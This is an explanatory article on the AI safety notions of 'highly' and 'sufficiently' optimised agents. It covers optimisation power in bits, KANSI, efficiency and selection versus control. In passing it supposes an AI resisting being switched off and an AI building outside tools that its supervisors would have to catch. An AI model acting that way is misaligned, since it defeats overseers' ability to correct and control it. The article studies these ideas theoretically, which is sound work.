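# "Sufficiently optimised" and "highly optimised" AI systems: what optimisation strength means and how it is measured

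## Where the two phrases come from and what a reader needs to know first

In writing on AI safety, a "highly optimised" system is one shaped by strong and general selection, training or design. A "sufficiently optimised" system has been shaped this way enough for a given conclusion to hold. Arguments about what very powerful AI will be like often start by assuming that a system meets one of these conditions. Both phrases come from two essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote for the website Arbital around 2015.

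The two essays are entries in Arbital, an unfinished encyclopaedia. Its founders meant it to succeed Wikipedia, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025). The project ended in 2017, and in February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, moved Arbital's public pages to LessWrong. Yudkowsky had written about 250,000 words for Arbital, most of them on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

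One of them is about agents, meaning systems that choose actions in pursuit of some goal. Yudkowsky and alexei (2015), in *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, hold that an agent with enough cognitive power to affect whether humanity survives will probably have undergone strong and general optimisation pressure. Either the process that made the agent powerful will have applied that pressure, or the agent will go on to apply it to itself. (The username "alexei" belongs to a second editor of the entry.)

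The companion essay, Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, argues that strong and general optimisation removes behaviour that leaves an agent plainly worse off when an alternative requiring little computation would have done better. People watching the agent should therefore be unable to predict any specific incoherence in its conduct. Choices are "coherent" if they fit one set of probabilities and one consistent set of values.

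Both claims depend on their adverbs. Without "sufficiently", the coherence thesis would be false, because natural selection optimised human beings, and Yudkowsky remarks that experimenters can easily get people to state preferences that contradict one another. The thesis can therefore only apply to agents optimised beyond some threshold, which the essay does not quantify. "Highly" has to mean optimised beyond that same threshold, because the conclusion that powerful agents are highly optimised is used as the premise for thinking they will be coherent. Yudkowsky and alexei use both adverbs. Their title has "highly optimized", while the body of the entry asks whether a powerful agent will have been "sufficiently optimized". They do not say how much optimisation pressure would count as either.

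### What optimisation is

Both essays use "optimisation" to mean moving outcomes up a ranking. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, explained the idea with a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the possible arrangements of those atoms is a vehicle, and most of the arrangements that are vehicles would suit a driver less well than the Corolla does. Even rearranging only the parts of the air conditioner, which can be done in thousands of ways, would nearly always leave the car without working air conditioning. The Corolla's engineers therefore hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possibilities, where the target is defined by how drivers would rank the results.

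The Corolla is optimised but not optimal, because a small fraction of the possible designs would be faster, safer or more economical.

Natural selection is the oldest example of such a process. Organisms differ through chance mutations, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. The ranking here is reproductive success, which nobody needs to have in mind. Although the mutations are random, selection retains them non-randomly, and over a few billion years the retained mutations have produced organisms as complex as rabbits.

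Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. They choose a loss function, which gives a larger number the worse the network's output is, so a lower loss ranks as better. An algorithm then works out which direction of change in each adjustable parameter would lower the loss, moves each parameter a little in that direction, and repeats. For example, if a network has a single parameter w and a loss of (w − 3)², then at w = 0 the loss is 9 and its slope is −6. Moving w downhill by one tenth of the slope's size brings it to 0.6 and lowers the loss to 5.76.

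A human planner compares outcomes before any of them happens. A chess player imagines several moves and the likely replies, ranks the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best one. Few of the legal moves win, so this too is a search for a small target. The player can reject a bad move without playing it, whereas natural selection can remove a bad mutation only after it appears in a living organism.

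### Rankings, utilities and the default

A **preference ordering** is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. A tenant who looks at eight flats and ranks them from first to eighth has one. The ranking shows that the tenant prefers the first flat to the second, but not by how much.

Such a ranking must not be circular. In evolution, gene variant A can outcompete B while B outcompetes C and C outcompetes A. A population that keeps cycling through these variants is not moving up any ranking, and in *Optimization* Yudkowsky does not count this cycling as optimisation.

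A **utility function** gives each outcome a number that shows how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. Suppose the tenant gives the best flat a utility of 10, a middling flat 6 and the worst flat 0. The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A 60 per cent chance of the best flat and a 40 per cent chance of the worst has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the tenant values this gamble and a guaranteed middling flat equally. A ranking alone could not settle that choice. Yudkowsky likewise says that a ranking is enough to judge an outcome that has already happened, but that judging a plan with uncertain results requires a utility function.

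The zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If every utility u becomes a·u + b, with a positive, then the expected utility E of every gamble becomes a·E + b. The gambles stay in the same order, so the agent makes the same choices. Doubling the tenant's numbers and adding 5 gives the three flats utilities of 25, 17 and 5. The gamble's expected utility is then 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17, which again equals the utility of the middling flat.

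We therefore can't learn anything about the tenant from a single utility or from the ratio of two utilities. The best flat scored 1.67 times as much as the middling one on the old numbers and scores 1.47 times as much on the new. The ratio of two differences stays the same, because subtracting one utility from another cancels b and dividing the differences cancels a. The gap between best and middling, divided by the gap between middling and worst, was 4/6 on the old numbers and is 8/12 on the new, both of which equal two thirds.

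In an example from Arbital, someone turns down a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing, to take $1 million for certain. If that person maximises expected utility, the first $1 million must add more than nine times as much utility as the next $4 million. To see why, set the utility of nothing at 0 and write u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of $1 million and $5 million. The choice means that u₁ > 0.9u₅. Subtracting 0.9u₁ from both sides gives 0.1u₁ > 0.9(u₅ − u₁), and multiplying by ten gives u₁ > 9(u₅ − u₁).

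The **default distribution** is the set of probabilities the outcomes would have had if the optimiser had not acted. If a letting agency assigns the eight flats by lot, each has a default probability of 1/8. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, allows "not acted" to mean either that the agent does nothing at all or that it takes some standard default action. The two readings can give different distributions, because a tenant who sends in the agency's usual form gets a flat by lot, while one who sends in nothing may get no flat.

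### Bits and KL divergence

**Bits** measure how improbable an event is, with each extra bit halving the probability. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads carries 1 bit, the tenant's favourite flat coming up in the lottery carries 3, and a one-in-a-million event carries about 20. Bits are convenient because they add across independent events, whose probabilities have to be multiplied. Winning the favourite flat in two separate lotteries has a probability of 1/64, which is 3 + 3 = 6 bits.

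Yudkowsky's **optimisation power** measures an optimiser's success in bits of this kind. It expresses how improbable an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would have been by default. His *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives the example of a single switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows which way the switch is set, and someone forces it to the safe position. If both settings were equally likely beforehand, forcing the switch takes one bit of optimisation power.

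Often an optimiser only shifts the odds. Suppose the person at the switch can get it to the safe position nine times in ten. **KL divergence**, which takes its name from the mathematicians Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, measures how far one whole probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

The sum runs over all outcomes x. With P at 90–10 and Q at 50–50, it is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. Forcing the switch with certainty gives 1 bit. Many authors use natural logarithms, which give the result in nats, so the 90–10 case comes to about 0.37 nats.

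KL divergence is not symmetrical. The divergence of 90–10 from 50–50 is 0.53 bits, but the divergence of 50–50 from 90–10 is about 0.74. KL divergence also measures only how far the probabilities moved, regardless of whether the move was for the better, so a saboteur who pushed the switch to the *destroyed* position nine times in ten would score the same 0.53 bits as the rescuer.

### Optimisers and optimised things

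An optimiser moves outcomes up a ranking, and an optimised thing is the product of that process. A Toyota Corolla is optimised but isn't an optimiser, because engineers optimised it and the finished car does not search for better cars. Yudkowsky explains in *Measuring Optimization Power* that the Corolla counts as optimised because it serves something people want, even though they may not value the car much for its own sake. Natural selection, by contrast, is an optimiser that nobody designed.

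Many things are both products of optimisation and optimisers themselves. Yudkowsky's example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers did their work once, when they wrote the program, but the program had to search for good moves in every game. Someone who asks how much optimisation went into one of Deep Blue's victories could mean the programmers' work or the machine's search, and the two amounts could be very different. Humans are another example. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* describes natural selection as optimising strings of DNA hard enough to produce humans, who then make plans of their own. The same entry raises the possibility that optimising an AI's components strongly enough could likewise produce agent-like processes inside it.

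Every trained neural network is optimised, because gradient descent set its parameters. It is also an optimiser if, when it runs, it compares options and picks the ones that rank highest. We can't tell whether it does this just from knowing that it was trained.

When Yudkowsky writes of "highly optimized" agents, he is describing what has happened to them. The usual name for this is **optimisation pressure**, meaning the selection, training or search applied to a system, as distinct from the result the system achieves. The pressure can come from outside, as when a company trains a model, or from the agent itself, if it rewrites its own program.

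In Yudkowsky's view, an agent can have a great deal of optimisation power without having undergone much optimisation pressure. *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, by Yudkowsky and Bagiński (as revised in November 2025), describes a scenario in which its thesis would fail. Developers run known algorithms on a very large amount of computing power, get a powerful intelligence, and then somehow keep it from modifying itself or building other agents. Such a system, abbreviated there as KANSI for "known-algorithm non-self-improving", might steer events very effectively, but Yudkowsky does not count it as highly optimised.

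## What "highly" and "sufficiently" optimised can mean

"Highly optimised" can describe a system's history, quality or power. It can mean that strong optimisation pressure went into making the system, that the system is close to the best possible for its task, however it came about, or that it steers outcomes strongly. Yudkowsky uses the phrase in the historical sense. A system with one of these properties usually, but not always, has the others, because long engineering effort tends to produce good machines and good machines tend to get results.

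### Where history, quality and power diverge

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other. Edsger Dijkstra told Communications of the ACM that he designed it in about 20 minutes, without pencil and paper. The algorithm records the shortest distance found so far from the starting point to each place. It repeatedly picks the nearest place whose distance is not yet final, marks that distance as final, and checks whether going through that place shortens the route to its neighbours. Suppose town A is 4 km by direct road from B and 1 km from C, and C is 2 km from B. Starting at A, the algorithm records 4 km for B and 1 km for C. It marks C's distance as final, finds that the route to B through C is 1 + 2 = 3 km, and replaces the 4 with a 3.

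The quality of Dijkstra's algorithm is high, but it is the best possible for one task and beatable at another that most people would describe in the same words. Theorists judge such algorithms by how fast the running time grows with the size of the network. Dijkstra's original version takes time proportional to n² on a network of n points. In 1987 Michael Fredman and Robert Tarjan cut this to time proportional to m + n log n, where m is the number of links, by storing the provisional distances in a better data structure. For a million points and three million links, that means roughly 23 million steps instead of a trillion. According to *Universal Optimality of Dijkstra via Beyond-Worst-Case Heaps* (2023), no algorithm can beat this rate of growth if it must also list the points in order of distance, as Dijkstra's does. If the order is not required, *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed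 Single-Source Shortest Paths* (2025), by Duan, Mao and colleagues, gives a faster method for networks with one-way links and few links per point. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) lowered the bound further for two-way links.

A route planner has optimisation power, but only over the route. On a street grid ten blocks by ten, 184,756 routes connect opposite corners without ever turning back. If a driver would otherwise have picked one of these at random, a planner that picks the quickest exerts about 17.5 bits of optimisation power.

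A harder problem is that an object can change outcomes without steering them. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, by the AI safety researcher Daniel Filan, gives a bottle cap as a counterexample to definitions that say a system optimises a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would if the system did not exist or did something random. The cap meets this definition because water stays in a capped bottle far more reliably than in an open one, but it is only a rigid object, made by an optimiser that wanted the water to stay in. Filan grants that Yudkowsky could exclude the cap because "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it than "optimiser". He therefore also uses a more complicated example, his liver. If it stopped working he would die and earn nothing, so it keeps his bank balance much higher than it would otherwise be, but nobody would say that it optimises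 his bank balance.

A reader replying to Filan imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms. It would stay on the bottle even if people tried hard to remove it, while an ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances. This suggests testing a system's optimisation power by varying the obstacles it faces. Filan wants a definition based on a system's internal workings, so that someone could check for optimisation without running the system. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that nobody had produced one, as far as he knew.

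Filan also describes failures in the other direction in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. In a Frankfurt-style thought experiment, a person acts freely, but a hidden mechanism would have forced the same act if they had decided otherwise. Similarly, if a heating controller has an identical backup, removing the controller would leave the room just as warm because the backup would take over. The controller therefore fails the test even though it is regulating the temperature.

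A system can become more powerful without any further design work. In an afternoon, a student could write a chess program that tries every legal move, every reply and so on, and picks the line that ends best. If it looks only two moves ahead, a decent club player will beat it. With enough computing power to follow every line to the end of the game, the same program would play perfectly.

Large neural networks have the opposite profile. Gradient descent may adjust billions of parameters over trillions of words of text, which is an enormous amount of optimisation pressure, but the resulting file has no effect until someone runs it. The network can then have little power if it only sorts e-mail, or a great deal if its operators let it run thousands of copies with access to other computers. Its quality is usually well short of the best possible, since a successor tends to outperform it.

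### KANSI

Yudkowsky's own example of separating cognitive power from optimisation is KANSI. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* gives the example of an AI that works out how proteins fold and builds nanotechnology by running "algorithms akin to deep learning" on Google's or Amazon's computers, while its builders continuously monitor the problems it is working on. People would understand the algorithms, which would make several safety problems much simpler, but the builders would give up any capability the AI could have gained through self-improvement. Nobody knows how much that is, so it is unclear whether a KANSI could be the first AI to reach a decisive level of capability.

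Wanting to build a KANSI isn't enough to get one. People who wanted to do arithmetic differently couldn't rewrite their own brains, so they built calculators. An AI that would prefer to think differently might similarly build outside tools to do the thinking, and supervisors would have to catch it every time.

A commenter on the entry saw no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design, which engineers already do with powerful software. A defender of the idea conceded that a network undergoing gradient descent can be described as "improving itself", but replied that such training does not change the algorithm so much that people no longer understand what is going on. On this account, whether a system counts as KANSI depends on human understanding of its algorithm, and the amount of optimisation pressure does not settle it.

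That doesn't fit well with judging how optimised a system is by its history. A deep-learning system on a huge cluster has undergone a lot of gradient descent, yet it can be a KANSI, which is meant to be the example of a powerful agent that is *not* highly optimised. The two are consistent only if we discount optimisation pressure on the parameters and count mainly pressure that redesigns how the agent thinks. The same ambiguity makes it hard to say whether today's models are KANSI.

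### Shah's objection to the word

The difficulty came up in February 2019 in a comment thread under Richard Ngo's essay *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had argued that any behaviour maximises some utility function. He read Yudkowsky as claiming that if we know an agent is intelligent, we can infer that it maximises expected utility. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety, replied that Yudkowsky explicitly disclaims this. Arbital's coherence essay says that a KANSI might not look coherent. Dai thought Shah had missed the distinction between being "cognitively powerful" and being "highly optimized".

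Shah accepted this, but wasn't sure what the distinction was meant to capture. He also thought that the caveat was a tiny part of Yudkowsky's writing, and that its tone made clear Yudkowsky considered the exception unlikely.

According to the thread, Yudkowsky gave a probability of 75 per cent to the thesis that relevant powerful agents will be highly optimised. Shah wrote that on his intuitive reading he would have said 95 per cent or more, because nobody is going to stumble on a powerful agent at random. On that reading, however, KANSI would be an example of the thesis rather than an exception. He argued that known algorithms such as Dijkstra's are already very optimised, and concluded, "idk what optimized is supposed to mean here."

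Dai was right about the text, since Yudkowsky does draw the distinction and KANSI makes no sense without it. But this does not tell Shah how to apply the word. The two probabilities can't be compared directly, because they are for different claims. Shah's 95 per cent is for the claim that powerful agents will not arise by accident, which is hard to deny and implies very little about how those agents will behave.

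Dijkstra's algorithm also shows why the distinction matters for coherence. A delivery firm could use it to find the shortest route for every trip and still send the same parcel back and forth between two depots because its sorting rules contradict each other. Excellent components don't make the whole firm's choices consistent, and only optimisation pressure on those choices would fix the problem. So a KANSI could contain algorithms as good as Dijkstra's and still not be "highly optimized" in Yudkowsky's sense.

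### "Strong" and "general" pressure

Yudkowsky's thesis is about "strong, general optimization pressures", and both adjectives can be interpreted in different ways. A reader's comment below Yudkowsky and alexei's entry considers several meanings. Pressure might be strong because selection favours the same trait over many generations, or because everything in the agent was built towards one trait with no serious competitor.

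Selection can be measured in bits. A filter that passes one candidate in 1,024 applies 10 bits of selection, as do ten successive filters that each pass half. The total is informative only if the filters favour the same thing. If a breeder keeps the largest dogs in one generation and the smallest in the next, the dogs change very little despite two rounds of strong selection.

"General" could describe the range of tasks. By that standard, training that rewards only good chess moves is narrow, however strong it is. The reader also suggests it could mean pressure on many or all aspects of the agent, or pressure towards being a general optimiser. Pressure can be general in one of these senses but not another. For example, developers could train a KANSI on an enormous range of tasks while leaving its learning algorithm exactly as they wrote it. The pressure would then be general across tasks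 but would not reach every part of the agent.

For the coherence thesis, the range of situations that the optimisation covers matters most. Strong pressure on an agent's chess moves does not push it to stop making contradictory choices about money. Arbital concedes that if some kind of pressure could produce a very advanced agent while reliably leaving one form of incoherence uncorrected, the argument would have a loophole there.

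### "Sufficiently" as a threshold

How much optimisation is sufficient depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Arbital uses "sufficiently advanced" as a placeholder whose threshold varies with the problem. For example, an AI might resist being switched off once it knows that it runs on a computer with an off-switch and chooses its actions for their consequences across many domains, even if it isn't better than humans at everything. Other conclusions, such as that an AI will find every strategy a human can, require a comparison with people.

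If "sufficiently optimised" means "optimised enough to appear coherent", then the sentence "sufficiently optimised agents appear coherent" is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything about a real machine. "Sufficiently optimised" needs a definition that someone could check before knowing whether the agent appears coherent.

### Efficiency relative to an observer

The clearest candidate meaning is efficiency. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* defines an agent as efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if the agent never makes a real error that the observer can systematically predict. The idea has separate versions for beliefs and actions.

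*Epistemic efficiency* means that the observer cannot predict which way the agent's estimates will be off. Write X for the true quantity, X̂ for the agent's estimate and I for everything the observer knows. Then one way to put the condition is

E[X̂ − X | I] = 0

The observer expects the error to average zero, but the estimate itself can still be badly wrong. A superintelligence would not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but we should not expect it to guess 10 per cent too high, because any reason we had to expect that bias would also be available to it, and it could correct its guess.

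Stock prices are the everyday example. Shares in large companies often turn out to have been mispriced, but hardly anyone can reliably predict a 10 per cent change over the coming month. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain why in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who buys Nintendo shares at $14.81 because *Super Mario Bros.* is a good game is relying on something the sellers already know. If traders had never heard of the game, the first fund to discover it would buy shares and push the price up until knowing about the game was no longer profitable.

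An agent is *instrumentally efficient* relative to an observer if its strategy does at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as any strategy the observer can think of. Suppose someone predicts that an AI that wants paperclips will follow plan X, but we can think of a plan Y that seems to yield more paperclips. If the AI is efficient relative to us, it won't follow X unless Y has a flaw we missed or X is better than it looks.

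Both versions are relative. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, is efficient relative to most players, who should doubt their own analysis when one of his moves looks bad. He is not efficient relative to the chess program Stockfish. A player who is only moderately stronger than the observer isn't efficient relative to them, because the observer can still correctly recognise some of that player's blunders. Companies also fall short of efficiency. A firm's share price often jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, which shows that many investors had recognised that keeping the executive was a mistake while the firm was still making it.

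Defining "sufficiently optimised" as "efficient" gives the term a definite meaning, but the definition nearly presupposes the coherence thesis. If we can foresee an agent wasting money on contradictory choices, we can think of a better strategy for it, so it isn't efficient relative to us. The open question is then whether real systems will reach this threshold.

Efficiency is also a demanding threshold. A commenter on Arbital's entry called it sufficient for many interesting phenomena but "not a necessary condition for almost anything". An AI could be dangerous while making mistakes that people can predict. A reply defending the concept agreed that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than an argument needs.

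Efficiency also depends only on performance, so an agent can be efficient without much history of optimisation. With unlimited computing power, the student's chess program would be efficient at chess relative to everyone. The same reply described efficiency as extremely plausible given enough raw cognitive power, which a KANSI might have. Such a KANSI could look coherent to us without being highly optimised in Yudkowsky's sense.

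### Selection and control

History and power also involve different kinds of optimisation. Abram Demski, who researches the theory of agents, distinguishes them in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try many options, score each one and output the best. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a search method that might propose weights for a neural network, measure how good they are, try again, and finally return a single set. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one attempt. The missile adjusts its course in response to its sensors, but each adjustment affects which options remain.

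A selection process has explicit options and scores, so we can compare its output with a randomly chosen option. For a controller, we have to decide what else could have happened, what would have happened without it and what it was aiming for. Demski therefore considers optimisation power fairly objective for selection processes and very subjective for controllers.

Demski objects to reserving the word "optimiser" for systems that search internally, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues did in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). That definition rightly excludes bottle caps, but it also excludes plants, which achieve complicated goals in complicated environments with no apparent search. He orders his examples from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs. A chess program is a controller because every move in the real game counts, but it chooses each move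 by selection, comparing many possible continuations first. He thinks systems start to seem like agents somewhere before chess programs in this ordering.

A controller that uses an internal search can score well as a selector within its model but badly as a controller in the world. For example, a route planner with an outdated map may select the best of the 184,756 routes on the map and still send the driver to a closed bridge.

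Selection can also produce controllers. Gradient descent selects the parameters of a network that then steers a robot, much as natural selection produced animals. When people call a trained agent highly optimised because of its history, they usually mean the selection that produced it, whereas its power is how well it controls events afterwards. *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive* (2026) similarly separates behaviour that some process selected for an outcome from behaviour guided by predictions about how to achieve it. The essay argues that all predictive optimisers emerged from selection and often still bear traces of it.

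Demski could not reduce the distinction between selection and control to a definition. Perfect feedback does not separate them, since a thermostat with a flawless thermometer is still a controller and gradient descent usually works from noisy estimates. He came closest with the idea that only the final result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. Evolution is a counterexample, because it is clearly a selection process and yet every organism in it actually lives or dies. He also considered whether selection and control might be two ways of analysing the same system, and ended the essay "still somewhat confused".

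## Optimisation power in bits

Power is easier to put into numbers than history or quality, because it depends only on results. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed a formula with two inputs, a preference ordering and some way of weighing the possible outcomes. If the outcomes form a finite list, simple counting will do. He counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved, divides by the total number of outcomes, and expresses the resulting fraction in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* replaces the count with the default distribution, so that the formula also covers outcomes that are not equally likely:

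OP(x) = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as x)

Here x is the outcome achieved, and P is the probability under the default distribution.

Suppose the tenant gets the second-best of the eight flats in the letting agency's lottery. Two of the eight flats are at least that good, so the default probability is 2/8 and the score is 2 bits. The best flat would score 3 bits, the fifth-best 0.68 and the worst 0, because every flat is at least as good as the worst. The score cannot be negative, so it doesn't distinguish a tenant whose scheme backfires from one who is unlucky.

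By luck alone, a tenant who takes whatever the lottery gives will score 1.1 bits on average, which is the mean of the eight possible scores. A score of one or two bits on a single occasion is therefore very weak evidence of skill. If the default results follow a bell curve, a result one standard deviation above the average scores about 2.7 bits, and a result three standard deviations above it scores about 9.5. Yudkowsky thinks most optimisation processes go far beyond this. A one-in-a-trillion result scores only about 40 bits, and someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

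An action with uncertain results gets the average of its possible scores, weighted by probability. If sending a reference gives the tenant an even chance of the best flat or the second-best, sending it scores 2.5 bits. The score would be the same whether the best flat was slightly or vastly nicer than the second-best, which is why later proposals include utilities.

Bits add across independent events, so a tenant who gets the second-best of eight flats in each of two cities scores 2 + 2 = 4 bits. This assumes that a pair of flats counts as "at least as good" only if it is at least as good in both cities. If the tenant instead likes a first and a third choice exactly as much as two second choices, six of the 64 possible pairs are at least as good, and the score falls to about 3.4 bits.

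### What a high score is evidence for

Yudkowsky also interprets the number in Bayesian terms, as a measure of how surprised an observer should be by such a good result if no optimiser were present. He therefore considers highly optimised events strong evidence for optimisers that produce them.

One reader objected that this repeats the mistake behind p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the data observed if nothing unusual is happening. But to weigh two hypotheses, we need the probability of the actual data under each. The reader gave the example of knowing in advance that any optimiser present would exert at least 100 bits. A 10-bit result would then be evidence against an optimiser, even though chance produces a result at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

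The reader allowed that the score might serve as evidence of an optimiser if an optimiser were equally likely to exert any number of bits. Even then, the score needs correcting. Chance gives a score between 10 and 11 bits about once in 2,048 tries, while an optimiser equally likely to score anywhere from 0 to 100 bits does so once in 100. Such a score is therefore about 20 times as likely from the optimiser as from chance, not 1,024 times as the raw score implies. A score between 5 and 6 bits is slight evidence against an optimiser. In the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a defender of the formula compared it to length, which measures how big an object is without defining what an object is. That comparison justifies using the formula to measure how much optimisation took place, but inferring an optimiser from a high score still requires a view about what optimisers tend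 to achieve.

The measure also requires a goal. Any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has a probability of one in 2³⁰, so we could credit any outcome with 30 bits by declaring afterwards that somebody wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky's remedy is to check whether supposing a goal shortens the total description of events. Naming an arbitrary sequence as the goal takes 30 bits, as many as reporting the flips, so supposing that a mind wanted it saves nothing. If all 30 flips come up heads and "all heads" takes five bits to state, supposing that goal could save up to 25 bits.

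We therefore need some of the evidence to support the hypothesis that there is an optimiser, some to work out its goal and some to estimate its power. Only the rest counts as a gain, and it is best used to predict events that haven't happened yet. One commenter asked whether an onlooker could take the person who forces the world-saving switch for a "photon maximiser", since forcing a switch must give off a little waste heat. That theory fails Yudkowsky's test once we look at what else the person does, because someone who wanted photons would have lit a fire.

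Even a short, accurate description of a system's goal isn't enough if a plainer description of the system does the same job, as with the bottle cap. Another commenter asked whether the principle of least action, a law of physics, was infinitely intelligent by Yudkowsky's definition, because the paths it picks out for moving bodies beat every alternative the commenter could think of. But physicists can calculate where a planet will be at each moment, so they don't need the idea that it is aiming at something. Yudkowsky thinks that idea becomes useful when disturbing a system makes its next steps unpredictable but we can still predict where it will end up.

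### The same formula in biology

Biologists arrived at the same formula while trying to measure complexity. Hazen, Griffin and colleagues (2007), in *Functional Information and the Emergence of Biocomplexity*, developed a proposal that the biologist Jack Szostak had made in 2003. They define "functional information" as

I(Eₓ) = −log₂ F(Eₓ)

where Eₓ is how well some configuration performs a function x, and F(Eₓ) is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform it at least that well. With N equally likely configurations, the value runs from 0 bits for the worst performance up to log₂N for a performance that only one configuration achieves. If no configuration can perform the function, the value is undefined.

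The chapter illustrates this with ten-letter messages reporting a fire on Main Street. There are 26¹⁰ possible strings (about 141 trillion), of which the chapter estimates that roughly 1,000 would bring a fire engine quickly, including FIREONMAIN and some misspellings. That comes to about 37 bits, although the chapter gives 36.

The formula has also been applied to laboratory data on RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. Some RNA strands can bind to a smaller molecule called GTP. Strands that bind GTP ten times as strongly are about 1,000 times rarer among random sequences, so a tenfold improvement requires about 10 more bits. Hazen and colleagues also generated ten million random programs in Avida, a simulated world of self-copying computer programs, and counted how often each carried out a given logical operation. The number of bits jumped at certain levels of performance, such as between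 48 and 49 repetitions, rather than rising smoothly. Hazen and colleagues suggest that the programs fall into unrelated families, each with its own maximum performance.

An RNA strand has the same functional information whether chance or selection produced it. Functional information is also relative to a function. An enzyme that scores highly for speeding up one reaction will score close to zero for most others. Yudkowsky's formula is similarly relative to a preference ordering.

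*On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland and colleagues, 2023) extends the idea of functional information to stars and minerals. It proposes a law of nature under which functional information increases whenever many configurations of a system undergo selection for a function. The paper also concedes that nobody can calculate functional information for most systems of interest. The calculation requires knowing how well every possible configuration performs, and finding one that works doesn't usually reveal how many others would work just as well.

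Scientists also have to decide what belongs in the set of possible configurations. In *Function, Complexity and Thermodynamics in Adaptive and Intelligent Soft-Matter Systems*, Attard (2026) applied the formula to gels, polymers and similar materials. The paper found no agreed conventions for the set of alternatives or for the level of performance that counts as success, and concluded that the resulting values can compare materials only qualitatively. Optimisation power has the same weakness. A threshold of 100 bits for "sufficiently optimised" would be meaningless without a stated set of alternatives to measure against.

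### Power and effort

A high score does not show that a result was hard to get. Opening a lock with ten dials of ten digits each has a one-in-ten-billion chance by default, so it scores about 33 bits whichever method a thief uses. A thief who can only test complete combinations will need about five billion attempts on average, while one who can feel each dial click into place needs to try at most 100 dial positions.

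One reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* called these two quantities **power** and **effort**. Power is what an observer sees if they care only about a mind's effect on the world. Effort, which this reader equated with optimisation pressure, depends on how the search works, and roughly equals the number of rounds of search multiplied by the resources each round uses. Many of the objections to Yudkowsky's formula come from people who expected it to measure effort.

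A task that scores more bits can be easier to do. The best-known example, from a commenter called Toby, compares two tasks that each involve writing ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the bits must make a pleasant song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less. If 2^9,000,000 strings qualified, for example, success would score a million bits. Yet a few lines of code can do the first task, while the second requires composing music.

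Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks trivial because the human mind finds the short program without noticeable effort. A mind unable to see the pattern might struggle over every bit, and might find MP3s easy to sing. Someone who could only submit random strings to a sealed testing machine would find the string of identical bits harder to hit. He thinks an account of what people call impressive has to include both optimisation power and a good deal about how humans think.

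His reply is right about the sealed machine, but it implies that the bits do not measure difficulty for any real agent. He also points out that people judge solutions against a base level of intelligence, so they may give no credit for an answer that a chimpanzee could not find. We can build such a baseline into the formula by changing the default from a computer that prints random bits to one that runs a randomly chosen program. If some 100-bit program prints ten million zeros, the string's default probability is at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and its score drops from nearly ten million bits to 100 or less.

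Another commenter, David, compared a climber that walks to the top of a single hill with one that finds the highest peak in a whole range. If the two landscapes are the same size and each climber reaches the single best point, both get the same score, although the second seems more capable. Yudkowsky answered that this was again a question about effort. A landscape's ruggedness depends on which points count as neighbours, and a short step for a human designer may be a very long one for natural selection, which changes DNA a little at a time.

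The shape of the fitness landscape can greatly change how many bits of optimisation evolution achieves. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) discusses a standard population genetics model in which a population starts with a random genome and keeps each beneficial mutation until no single change helps. If every site in the genome affects fitness independently, the landscape has only one peak, and the population always reaches the best possible genome. For a bacterium with five million sites, that is one genome out of 4⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or ten million bits. If every site interacts with every other, the landscape has a great many peaks, and evolution stops after about 17 beneficial mutations. The final genome only has to be fitter than the 15 million genomes one mutation away, which amounts to roughly 24 bits.

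So the same process of mutation and selection can score ten million bits or a couple of dozen, depending on the landscape. Each score is a correct measure of what was achieved in that case, but not of natural selection itself. David suggested averaging a searcher's score over a class of landscapes. A simple hill-climber would then score lower than a searcher that can cross a mountain range, because it would often get stuck on a low peak.

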